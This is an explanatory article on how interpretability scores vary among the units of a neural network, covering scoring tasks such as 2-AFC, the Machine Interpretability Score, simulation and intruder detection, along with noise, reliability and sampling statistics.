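# How interpretability varies between the units of one neural network, and how to sample units when evaluating it

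## What is a unit, and how is its interpretability scored?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of weights, and nobody writes down what each part of the finished network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the network's internals. A common first step is to divide the network into small pieces, called units, and ask what makes each one activate.

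Units differ a lot in how well people can tell what they respond to. One may activate on dog snouts and little else, while another in the same layer activates on pictures with nothing in common that anyone can see. A network has thousands of units, sometimes millions, and having people judge them all costs too much, so researchers score a sample and generalise to the rest. How reliable that generalisation is depends largely on how much the units differ and how noisy each unit's score is.

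### Neurons, channels and latents

The simplest unit is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. Networks for images often contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, or feature map. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) treated each channel as one unit and averaged its grid, so that each image gives the unit a single activation.

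In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length or negation (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Many other neurons are hard to interpret this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, as long as each feature is active only rarely (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The features then have to share neurons. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained a language model whose neurons are interpretable by design, distilled one of its components into an ordinary dense version, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones.

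A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that tries to find features directly, since they may share neurons. Its encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately while keeping nearly all of the list at zero. Each entry in the list corresponds to one direction in the layer's activations, called a latent. (Many papers say "feature", but Sharkey and colleagues note that this word has several meanings.) The SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) had up to 262,000 latents each, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

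Researchers evaluating language models now often score latents instead of neurons, mainly because latents get higher interpretability scores. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons, even when they made the neurons sparser by keeping only the most active ones on each token (a word or piece of a word). Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract latents from models with billions of parameters.

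Neurons are still relevant, though. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing what a model computes. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many features of transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, "neurons in disguise". SAE latents also miss some of the information in a layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million latents. The model's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. So even a perfect average score across latents would not mean that people understood everything in the layer.

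### From one trial to a model's score

The standard human test for image models is a two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC) task. Borowski and colleagues designed it, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran it on a large scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

Each trial concerns one unit. Before the trial, the researchers run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly each activates that unit. The screen shows nine reference images from the top of the ranking on one side and nine from the bottom on the other. Between them are two more photographs, the queries, one from each end of the ranking. The participant has to pick the query that activates the unit strongly, and does so by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beside it to indicate confidence. The participant then sees whether the choice was right.

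The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the strongly activating pictures were the "favorite images" of a computer program, and found no significant difference between lay people and experts. In their first experiment, ten participants judged 45 channels of an image classifier and chose correctly 92% of the time. With synthetic reference images, which an optimisation procedure generates to activate the channel as strongly as possible, they chose correctly 82% of the time. With no reference images, they stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that the query pair alone is not enough to identify the answer.

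Zimmermann and colleagues applied the task to nine vision models, with 84 randomly selected units in each. They collected 30 answers per unit, each from a different crowd worker, and chose that number to limit the noise in each score. Each unit had ten different sets of images, and three people answered each set, so a single confusing photograph can't determine the unit's score.

The human interpretability score is the share of correct answers. A unit with 24 correct answers out of 30 scores 0.80, and the confidence ratings play no part. The model's score is then the plain average of its 84 unit scores. For each model and each type of reference image, 63 workers who had passed the attention checks completed 40 trials apiece, which makes the required 2,520 answers. (An automated substitute, the Machine Interpretability Score or MIS, estimates the human score from image similarity.)

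A score of 0.9 is good evidence that people can recognise what drives a unit to its extremes, but much weaker evidence about the unit's everyday behaviour. The queries come from the far ends of the ranking, where the task is easiest. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme queries, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell steeply even at the 99th percentile, and the units that people found easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

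### How language-model units get their scores

With text, the judge is usually another language model, and most methods begin by having a model write an explanation of the unit. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, an explainer model receives 40 text snippets on which a latent is active, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses that description to predict the latent's behaviour on other text. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

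*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the first such method, simulation. Given the explanation and a passage, the scorer estimates how strongly the unit activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true activations, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together. OpenAI, which did the work, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

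Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often run it only on text where the unit is active, which can hide errors in an explanation. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" fits every activating example. It is still too broad, because the latent doesn't activate on most other uses of the word, but researchers can only discover this by testing the explanation on text where the latent is inactive.

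Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, therefore proposed cheaper tests that include such text. In detection, the scorer receives whole snippets and predicts whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. An explanation that names the right words but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. With the open model Llama 3.1 70b as scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the text. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), simulation and the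 software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work dominate current practice.

A bad score on any of these tests can mean either that the unit is unintelligible or that the explainer described it badly. Intruder detection removes this ambiguity by dropping the explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five snippets, four of which activate the latent, and ask which one does not. This task is the closest to 2-AFC, and both people and models can do it. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves and averaged 65% correct. Here too the extremes were easier, and they averaged 78% on snippets from the strongest tenth of activations. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents similarly to the humans (rank correlation 0.85).

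These scores sit on different scales, and 0.6 means something different on each.

| Task | What the score is | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | share of correct choices between two images | 0.5 |
| Simulation | correlation of estimated with true activations | 0 |
| Detection | balanced accuracy or AUC, whole snippets | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | balanced accuracy or AUC, marked tokens | 0.5 |
| Intruder detection | share of correct choices among five snippets | 0.2 |

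Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating items that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating items that it rejects. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) use AUC, the probability that a random activating item gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. They also warn that a single latent's score can change a good deal with arbitrary choices in the pipeline, such as which example texts it draws, even when the average over latents barely changes.

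Chance is sometimes the wrong baseline too. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on latents of GPT-2 small, in which non-activating snippets carried 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given only the number of marks on the non-activating snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language-model scorers, which had the explanations, reached 0.838. Chen concludes that the level of such a score reveals little about the explanation, though the results do not show that published rankings of latents are wrong. Text pipelines need a control like Borowski and colleagues' condition without reference images.

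### Spread, standard error and noise

Published comparisons mostly report averages over units, with an error bar. An invented example shows what the error bar leaves out. Suppose ten units of one network each receive 30 answers in the 2-AFC task, of which 30, 29, 28, 27, 26, 25, 23, 21, 18 and 16 are correct. The unit scores then range from 1.00 down to 0.53, with a mean of 0.81.

The spread is the standard deviation of the units' scores, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the mean. It is 0.16 in this example. Testing more units gives a better estimate of the spread but does not make it smaller, because the spread comes from differences between the units (plus some noise in their scores).

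The standard error indicates how much the mean would typically vary between random samples of the same size. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of units. For ten units that is 0.16/√10, or 0.05. For 84 units with the same standard deviation it would be 0.017, and the usual 95% interval for the mean would run from about 0.78 to 0.84.

Each unit's score also contains noise because it is based on a limited number of answers. If a person has probability *p* of answering correctly and the unit receives *n* independent answers, the noise has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a unit with a true score of 0.70 and 30 answers, this is 0.08, so a second round of testing could easily return 0.62 or 0.78. For a true score of 0.90, it is 0.05. Collecting more answers per unit reduces this noise, but testing more units does not. The formula probably underestimates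 the noise slightly in the real experiments, because people who see the same set of images face the same difficulties, so their answers are not fully independent.

The bars in Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine models show uncertainty about the mean over units, as 95% confidence intervals. According to the caption, they do not show the variance of the underlying data. In Borowski and colleagues' "92 ± 2%", the 2% is two standard errors of an average over participants, so it is even less informative about differences between units. The bars in either paper could be narrow even if the units differed as much as the ten invented ones, whose scores ranged from barely above guessing to perfect.

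## How widely do the units of one network differ?

Zimmermann and colleagues began their nine-model experiment to learn whether larger and newer vision models have units that people find easier to understand. The smallest model, GoogLeNet, is an image classifier from 2014 with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. With natural photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant.

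Within each model, however, Zimmermann and colleagues reported "considerable differences between individual units". They published the human answers for 767 units so that others could look for the cause. Their pilot study, in which the participants were the first authors and other lab members, gives a rough size for these differences. The average scores of its two models differed by 0.10, while the standard deviation of the scores was 0.15. A typical unit was therefore further from its own model's average than the two averages were from each other, although some of that 0.15 is noise.

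They also tested whether units are easier to interpret if they activate at one clear spot in the image, or if they activate only rarely. Neither property predicted the scores. For the first property, the rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 depending on the model. Scores with photographs as reference images and scores with synthetic ones correlated strongly in some models and weakly in others, so a unit's score depends partly on the kind of example people see.

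Eighty-four units per model are too few to show how interpretability is distributed within a network, for instance whether it has a few very bad units or many mediocre ones. Showing this requires scoring every unit in the network, so the scoring has to be automated.

### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participant in the 2-AFC task with a measure of image similarity. A person who has seen the references will probably pick the query that looks more like the positive ones, and a program can apply the same rule.

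For each unit, the program ranks the training photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, by how strongly they activate the unit, and takes the 200 strongest and the 200 weakest. At each end, the 180 most extreme photographs become references and the other 20 become queries. This is enough for 20 tasks, each with nine positive references (the set *E*⁺), nine negative references (*E*⁻), one positive query *q*⁺ and one negative query *q*⁻.

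The similarity measure is DreamSim, a model whose developers fine-tuned it to match human judgments of how alike two images look. It turns each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a query *q* and the nine images in a set *E*. The program computes how much closer each query is to the positive references than to the negative ones:

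Δ⁺ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)

Δ⁻ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)

It then subtracts the second number from the first. This step is necessary because both queries may look more like the positive references, and the right choice is then the query for which the gap is larger. Finally, the program converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly:

*p* = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

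The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An input of zero gives 0.5, which corresponds to guessing, and large positive inputs give values close to 1. The unit's MIS is the average of *p* over its 20 tasks.

The number α determines how quickly *p* moves away from 0.5 as the difference grows. It is the only parameter that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted. They set it to 0.16, using a random 5% of the units with human scores, so that the MIS covered roughly the same range as those scores. Because α mainly stretches or compresses the scale, it has little influence on which of two units scores higher, so the fit can't be the reason the MIS ranks units in much the same order as people do.

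However, the printed formula cannot produce the highest published scores, which reach 0.99. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ cannot exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would keep every score below 0.66. Presumably the code divides by 0.16 or uses similarities on a larger scale.

As an invented example of the calculation with division, suppose the positive query has an average similarity of 0.50 to the positive references and 0.30 to the negative ones, so Δ⁺ is 0.20. The negative query's averages are 0.28 and 0.33, so Δ⁻ is −0.05. The difference Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is 0.25. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 1.56, and the sigmoid of that is 0.83.

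Because *p* is a probability, the MIS also reflects how clear each choice is. If the correct query is only slightly favored in all 20 tasks, the unit may get an MIS of 0.6, while a person who noticed the same small difference every time would score 1.0. The MIS and human scores can therefore rank units similarly but have distributions of different shapes.

### Testing the score against people

Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the human answers from the nine-model experiment. Across models, the average MIS and the average human score had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a rank correlation of 0.94. Across individual units, both correlations were 0.80. (Noise in the human scores would keep even a perfect predictor well below 1.)

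The figure for models is higher, but it is weak evidence about units. The team also computed the score with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. Across models, these did just as well as DreamSim, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Across units, DISTS reached only 0.70 and LPIPS about 0.5. A measure can therefore rank networks almost perfectly but still be inaccurate for individual units, because the errors on units largely cancel when they are averaged.

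The figure of 0.80 pools units from all nine models, so it does not directly show how well the MIS separates the units of a single network. The second test examined this in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, another widely used image classifier. In each network, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the MIS of every unit that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 crowd workers judged these units in the usual 2-AFC task.

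The human scores were close to the predictions. People did best on the units with the highest MIS, worse on units that the earlier experiment had drawn at random, and worst on those with the lowest MIS. These differences were statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because the predictions were made before the human scores were collected. Selecting the most extreme of several thousand scores also tends to select units whose scores are too high or too low by chance. If the MIS had consisted largely of such errors, the human scores of the highest and lowest groups would have been closer to the middle.

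In this new data the MIS and the human scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85. This somewhat overstates how well the MIS predicts human scores, since prediction is easier when half the units are very easy and the other half very hard. The experiment shows that the MIS can find the units at the two ends of a network's range, but it is weaker evidence that the MIS can order the many units in between. Zimmermann and colleagues show four units whose MIS is well above their human score and four whose MIS is well below it.

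It also shows most clearly how much the easiest and hardest units differ. GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units, so each group of 42 is about 0.6% of the network. People are almost never wrong on the easiest units but do only moderately better than guessing on the hardest, even though GoogLeNet was the most interpretable of all the networks the team later scored.

### Seventy million units

Because they no longer needed human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, nearly all from the public library timm. They excluded each model's first and last layers, as well as units whose activation is the same for every ImageNet photograph. Such units are rare in most models but make up more than 5% of the units in 22 of them.

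The averages of the 835 models run from about 0.80 to 0.91. To show the spread within each model, the paper plots the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of units. The top of this range is close to 0.95 in nearly every model, but the bottom is much lower in models with low averages, so their ranges are wider.

So the best units are about equally interpretable in every model, and models differ mainly in how bad their worse units are. The average therefore understates the differences between models, which were larger when the team ranked the models by their 5th percentile instead.

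In a typical layer, the 5th percentile of the units' scores is roughly 0.70 to 0.76, the median 0.84 to 0.89, and the 95th percentile 0.93 to 0.96. The middle 90% of the units in one layer thus cover about 0.2 on the scale, nearly twice the distance between the best and the worst of the 835 averages. These are rough estimates from plots in the paper's appendix, which group layers by relative width.

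| What is compared | Lower MIS | Higher MIS |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of the 835 models | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5th and 95th percentile of units within a layer | about 0.73 | about 0.95 |
| 42 lowest and 42 highest units of GoogLeNet | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 42 lowest and 42 highest units of ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

These figures apply to the easiest version of the task. Scores were clearly lower when the team repeated the census with queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of activation.

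Zimmermann and colleagues tentatively explain why a network ends up with units that are hard to interpret. They trained a ResNet-50 and computed the MIS after every pass through the training data. The average rose to about 0.93 in the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces some of them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. The units whose scores fell most fit this explanation, because the images that activated them most strongly shared an obvious visual feature early in training but not by the end. Across the census, more accurate classifiers also tended to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of about −0.5.

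### One group of units or two?

Two networks can have the same average and range of unit interpretability but different distributions. The team examined the distributions in 15 models: the five with the narrowest ranges, five in the middle and the five with the widest.

In the first ten networks, the distribution has a single peak and is skewed to the left. Most units have high scores, and progressively fewer have lower scores, down towards 0.5. Networks like these have no natural boundary between interpretable and uninterpretable units, so any cutoff is a matter of choice.

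The distributions for the five most variable models have two peaks. The larger peak is similar in average and shape to the single peak of the least variable models. The smaller one is slightly above 0.5, close to random, so its units are almost unintelligible in this task.

Such a group can lower a model's average even if the rest of the network is no worse than usual. Suppose, as an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, that the ordinary units of every model average 0.90 and the bad ones average 0.55. A model's average is then 0.90 with no bad units, 0.865 if 10% are bad, and 0.80 if 29% are bad. Varying the share of bad units alone would produce nearly the whole range of averages found in the census.

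In the model with 29% bad units, almost no units score near the average of 0.80. About seven in ten score around 0.90, and the rest score around 0.55. Most of the network is therefore as clear as the best models, but a reader who saw only the average might think that every unit was a little harder to understand. Someone tracing how this model works could rely on most units and set aside the bad group, whereas a network with uniformly lower scores would require some caution with every unit.

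Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that a subset of uninterpretable units can explain most of the differences between models' averages. The upper end of the range is constant across the whole census, which supports this conclusion. But these units form a separate group only in the models that they selected for having the widest ranges. In the other models they examined, the length of the lower tail explains the differences instead.

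The four most variable of the models with two peaks also have an unusual design. Three are versions of ResMLP and one is called gMixer, and all four use fully connected layers in place of convolutions or attention. None of the nine models that people judged has this design, so the evidence that their low-scoring units are unintelligible comes from the MIS alone. The paper shows one of the lowest-scoring units from each of the four models, and three of these units come from layers that mix information between positions in the image. A unit in such a layer may depend more on a position than on any visible feature. If so, part of the second group could result from what the census counts as a unit. This is a conjecture, and human scores for a few dozen of these units would do much to settle it.

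### The spread among latents

No such census with human validation exists for language models. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's 2023 scoring of explanations for GPT-2's neurons, in which only about 0.3% of the neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Some interpretable neurons may have scored low because their explanations were poor.

Intruder detection avoids this problem. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents from four SAEs trained on different layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. The latents averaged 65%, but their scores varied widely. A third of them (about 19) were clear, scoring above 80%, while one in seven (8) were close to unintelligible, scoring below 30% where guessing gives 20%. The other 29 or so fell in between.

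These scores can be roughly compared with the image results by assuming that on each trial a judge either recognises the answer or guesses. Under that assumption, 80% in the five-way task corresponds to about 88% in a two-way task, and 30% to 56%. By this measure, one latent in seven falls below the average of GoogLeNet's 42 hardest units. This doesn't show that latents vary more than channels do, because the tasks are not equally hard. Paulo and Belrose drew their snippets from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas the 2-AFC task uses only the extremes.

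The sample also has limits. The judges were the authors, who knew the field and could learn about a latent as they went along. Most latents received 10 to 20 prompts, and some only 8. With 15 prompts, the measured score of a latent whose true score is 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, enough by itself to spread the measured scores considerably. The latents near the ends of the range therefore probably have true scores somewhat closer to the middle.

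In the intruder detection experiment, accuracy for the group of most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even on snippets that activated the latent only weakly. But in the image experiment, units that were easy with extreme queries often became hard with milder ones. Some of this difference comes from the method, because a latent's intruder detection score is an average over all activation strengths, and a latent that failed on the weak ones would have had trouble getting into the top group.

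Two other studies give some information about how scores vary among latents, though neither was designed to measure this. The first, *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), is a benchmark for comparing SAEs. It gives a language model pairs of stories that describe a subject in opposite ways, for example an immensely powerful computer and a device that can't calculate anything. For each latent, it measures how much the average activation changes between the two stories and how far the latent's response to the subject departs from its usual level. In the paper's example for the subject "computer", a few latents score high on these measures and the great majority score near zero.

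Gulko and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability is concentrated in a few latents, but the evidence for that is weak. An SAE is supposed to leave nearly all of its latents inactive on any given text, so a latent that responds clearly and exclusively to dog breeds would score near zero on stories about computers. The plot shows how many latents respond to one subject, not how many are understandable. The final score wouldn't reveal the spread either, because each of its two components uses only the value of the most responsive latent.

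The second study is more informative. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulation method to SAEs for vision models. They divided each image into 16 patches, and a captioning model described each patch. A language model then explained each latent from the captions of five images and predicted its activations on the patches of ten others. The score was again a correlation. They tested 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and dataset, with 200 latents in each.

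The average scores of the 27 combinations range from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues don't report standard deviations, but they do report each combination's median and the share of its latents whose correlation differs significantly from zero, which ranges from 36% to 81%. With 160 patches per latent, a correlation has to lie beyond about ±0.16 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The standard deviations can therefore be roughly estimated from the reported figures, though this calculation is not theirs.

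In the combination with the highest share of significant latents, 81% are significant and the median correlation is 0.38. The remaining fifth or so have correlations within 0.16 of zero. In another combination, 57% are significant even though the median is only 0.05. At most half of the latents can lie above the median, so at least 7% must have correlations below −0.16, meaning that their predicted activations tended to go up when the actual ones went down. An average near zero can therefore come from a mix of latents with moderately good explanations and latents with misleading ones.

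It is unclear how much of this spread comes from the latents themselves, because the scores also depend on the captions and on the language model. For one SAE, replacing a 2-billion-parameter scorer with a 12-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 0.20 to 0.35. The accompanying user study compared the method with 16 people, but on only two latents, one for branches and one for water. Both were clear, so the study doesn't test whether the score distinguishes clear latents from obscure ones. The 200 latents were the most active of those that passed a frequency filter, out of 12,288 in total, so the other 98% might score higher or lower.

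### Do sparse autoencoders narrow the spread?

If SAEs gave every latent a single clear meaning, the average interpretability score would rise and the spread would shrink, because no units would be hard to interpret. SAEs may instead produce many interpretable latents but leave a considerable number that are not.

The evidence mostly suggests that SAE latents are more interpretable on average than a network's original units, with exceptions. For language models, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found higher scores for latents than for neurons. For vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to compare SAE latents with the original channels in two layers. In the GoogLeNet layer, the channels already averaged 0.91, and the latents did about equally well. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, the channels averaged 0.854, while SAEs with ten times as many units reached up to 0.922.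 SAEs seem to help most in layers whose original units are less interpretable.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared latents with the raw activations of DINO, an image model, at four depths, and found that which scored higher depended on the metric. Latents had higher average simulation scores at every depth, though the difference was negligible at the earliest one. Raw activations scored higher at every depth on a second measure, which is based on how closely the images that activate a unit resemble one another. The simulation comparison is also weaker at the three earlier depths, because the averages at each leave out between 127 and 181 raw units whose scores were undefined, their true and predicted activations being all zero. If the team scored 200 units at each depth, as in its other experiments, as few as 19 remained.

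None of these comparisons reports the spread of scores in both sets of units, and a higher average does not show whether the spread changed. If good units in the ResNet-50 layer had an MIS of 0.95 and bad ones 0.55, the original average of 0.854 would mean that 24% of the channels are bad, and the SAE's 0.922 would mean that 7% of the latents are. The SAE would then have narrowed the spread. But the same averages could also arise if every unit scored about 0.07 higher than before, which would leave the spread unchanged.

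Even in the favourable case, the number of bad units would go up, because the SAE has ten latents for every original channel. For every 100 channels, 24 of them bad, there would be 1,000 latents, 70 of them bad. A latent picked at random would be more likely to be clear than a channel picked at random, but someone who wants to account for everything in the layer would have more unexplained units than before.

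The studies establish that interpretability still varies widely among SAE latents. Paulo and Belrose found latents near both ends of the scale in a sample of only 56, and the vision SAEs contain some latents that a language model can predict well and others that it can't predict at all. It is unknown whether neurons from the same layers would have varied even more, because Paulo and Belrose did not test any. To find out, researchers would have to score both kinds of unit from one layer on the same task and compare the standard deviations and lowest percentiles as well as the averages. For vision models, this would take little extra work because the MIS already assigns a score to every channel and every latent.

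## How much of the measured difference belongs to the units themselves?

When one unit scores 0.95 and another 0.70, part of the gap may come from noise in the two scores. On average, this noise makes units look more different than they are, so estimating how much they really differ requires estimating how much spread the noise adds and subtracting it.

### Separating the units from the noise

Let *p* be a unit's true score in the 2-AFC task, meaning the share of correct answers it would get with no limit on the number of people and images. If the unit receives *n* independent answers, its measured score varies around *p* with a variance of *p*(1−*p*)/*n*. Across many units, the variance of the measured scores, *s*², is the between-unit variance *b*² plus the average of this noise:

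*s*² = *b*² + (*m*(1−*m*) − *b*²)/*n*

Here *m* is the mean score, and the expression in the outer brackets equals the average of *p*(1−*p*) over the units. Solving for *b*² gives:

*b*² = (*s*² − *m*(1−*m*)/*n*) × *n*/(*n*−1)

Suppose a network's units have a mean score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15, with each score based on 30 answers. The measured variance is 0.0225, and *m*(1−*m*)/*n* is 0.0053. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by *n*/(*n*−1) gives a between-unit variance of 0.0178, or a standard deviation of about 0.133. Reliability is the between-unit variance divided by the measured variance, so it is 0.0178/0.0225, or about 0.79.

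About a fifth of the variance in this example is noise, but removing it only reduces the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.133. Reliability for the same units would be about 0.56 with 10 answers per unit instead of 30, and about 0.93 with 100.

These inputs resemble those of the nine-model experiment. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers because they accepted a noise standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit's score. That precision is enough to separate very clear units from very obscure ones, but not to rank units that are close together. If two units have true scores of 0.85 and 0.75, the second will score higher about one time in six.

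The calculation also treats the answers as independent, although three people answered each set of images. If answers to the same set were correlated at 0.2, which is a guess, the noise variance would be 40% larger. The between-unit standard deviation would then fall to 0.126 and the reliability to 0.70. The published data contain the individual answers and the images, so others could estimate the actual correlation.

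### Why the best units fall back

Some units rank at the top because they are very interpretable, and others because noise raised their scores. The noise does not carry over to a new test, so the best-scoring units tend to score lower when researchers test them again, and the worst-scoring ones tend to score higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The expected score on a retest is approximately *m* + *R*(*x* − *m*), where *x* is the unit's first score and *R* the reliability. In the illustration, a unit with 30 correct answers out of 30 would be expected to score about 0.96 the next time, and a unit with 15 out of 30 about 0.56. Another way to get the same result is to add eight imaginary answers to every unit, 80% of them correct, before calculating its score. (The rule is exact if the true scores follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions.)

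Presenting the ten best of 84 tested units with their original scores therefore makes them look slightly better than they are. Selecting units with one set of answers and reporting their scores from another avoids this. The same problem affects attempts to improve a network. If a team picks the worst units, changes the training and tests them again, some of the improvement would have appeared without any change, so the team needs a comparison group of equally bad units that it left alone.

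These shifts are small at a reliability of 0.79, but they grow as reliability falls. At a reliability of 0.20, a unit that scored 0.30 above average would be expected to be only 0.06 above average.

### What the noise ceiling means

Noise in the human scores also limits how well any automated measure can predict them. The noise ceiling is the correlation expected from a perfect measure, and it equals the square root of the reliability. In the illustration, that is √0.79, or 0.89.

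Zimmermann and colleagues reported a noise ceiling of 0.82 for the human scores they used to test the MIS. The MIS reached a correlation of 0.80 with those scores, so they described its performance as almost perfect. To estimate the ceiling, they treated each unit's measured score as its true probability of a correct answer, simulated 30 new answers per unit, calculated a correlation, and repeated this 1,000 times.

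It is unclear which correlation they calculated. The paper describes it as the correlation between the MIS and the simulated scores, but adding noise to the human scores could only have lowered that correlation below 0.80. Perhaps they correlated the measured scores with the simulated ones, in which case 0.82 would be the square root of a reliability of 0.67. But the measured scores already contain noise, so treating them as true exaggerates the differences between units and makes the ceiling too high. Correcting for this would lower the ceiling to about 0.7, and the MIS could hardly have reached 0.80.

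The numbers are more consistent if 0.82 is the correlation between two simulated rounds of answers, which estimates the reliability itself. After the same correction, the reliability would be about 0.78, close to the value in the illustration, and the ceiling would be about 0.88. (These calculations are not in the paper.) The MIS would then have a correlation of about 0.91 with the units' true scores, which is still very good but leaves some room for a better measure.

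### How stable are automated scores?

With language models, the choice of text, the explanation and the scoring can each add noise. To measure this noise, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one step at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Apertus-8B (8 billion). For each condition, they aimed to sample about 250 latents at random from those active on the evaluation text.

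They calculated four scores for each latent. Three were simulation, detection and fuzzing. The fourth, purity, measures whether the passages that activate a latent most strongly are also the ones that clearly express the concept in its explanation. The language model Gemini Flash did all the scoring, and four things varied:

- **Corpus.** The team explained and scored each latent separately on four collections of text: the Pile, which is what the SAEs were trained on, C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub.
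- **Draw.** Five times over, they picked ten snippets at random from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly, and produced a new explanation and new scores.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each explanation three times, and the team scored all four versions on the same text.

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the between-unit variance divided by the sum of that variance and the run-to-run variance within units. An ICC of 1 means that every latent gets the same score in every run, and an ICC near 0 means that a latent's score in one run is almost useless for predicting its score in the next. They treated values below 0.50 as poor and those of at least 0.75 as good. In each cell below, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

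| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

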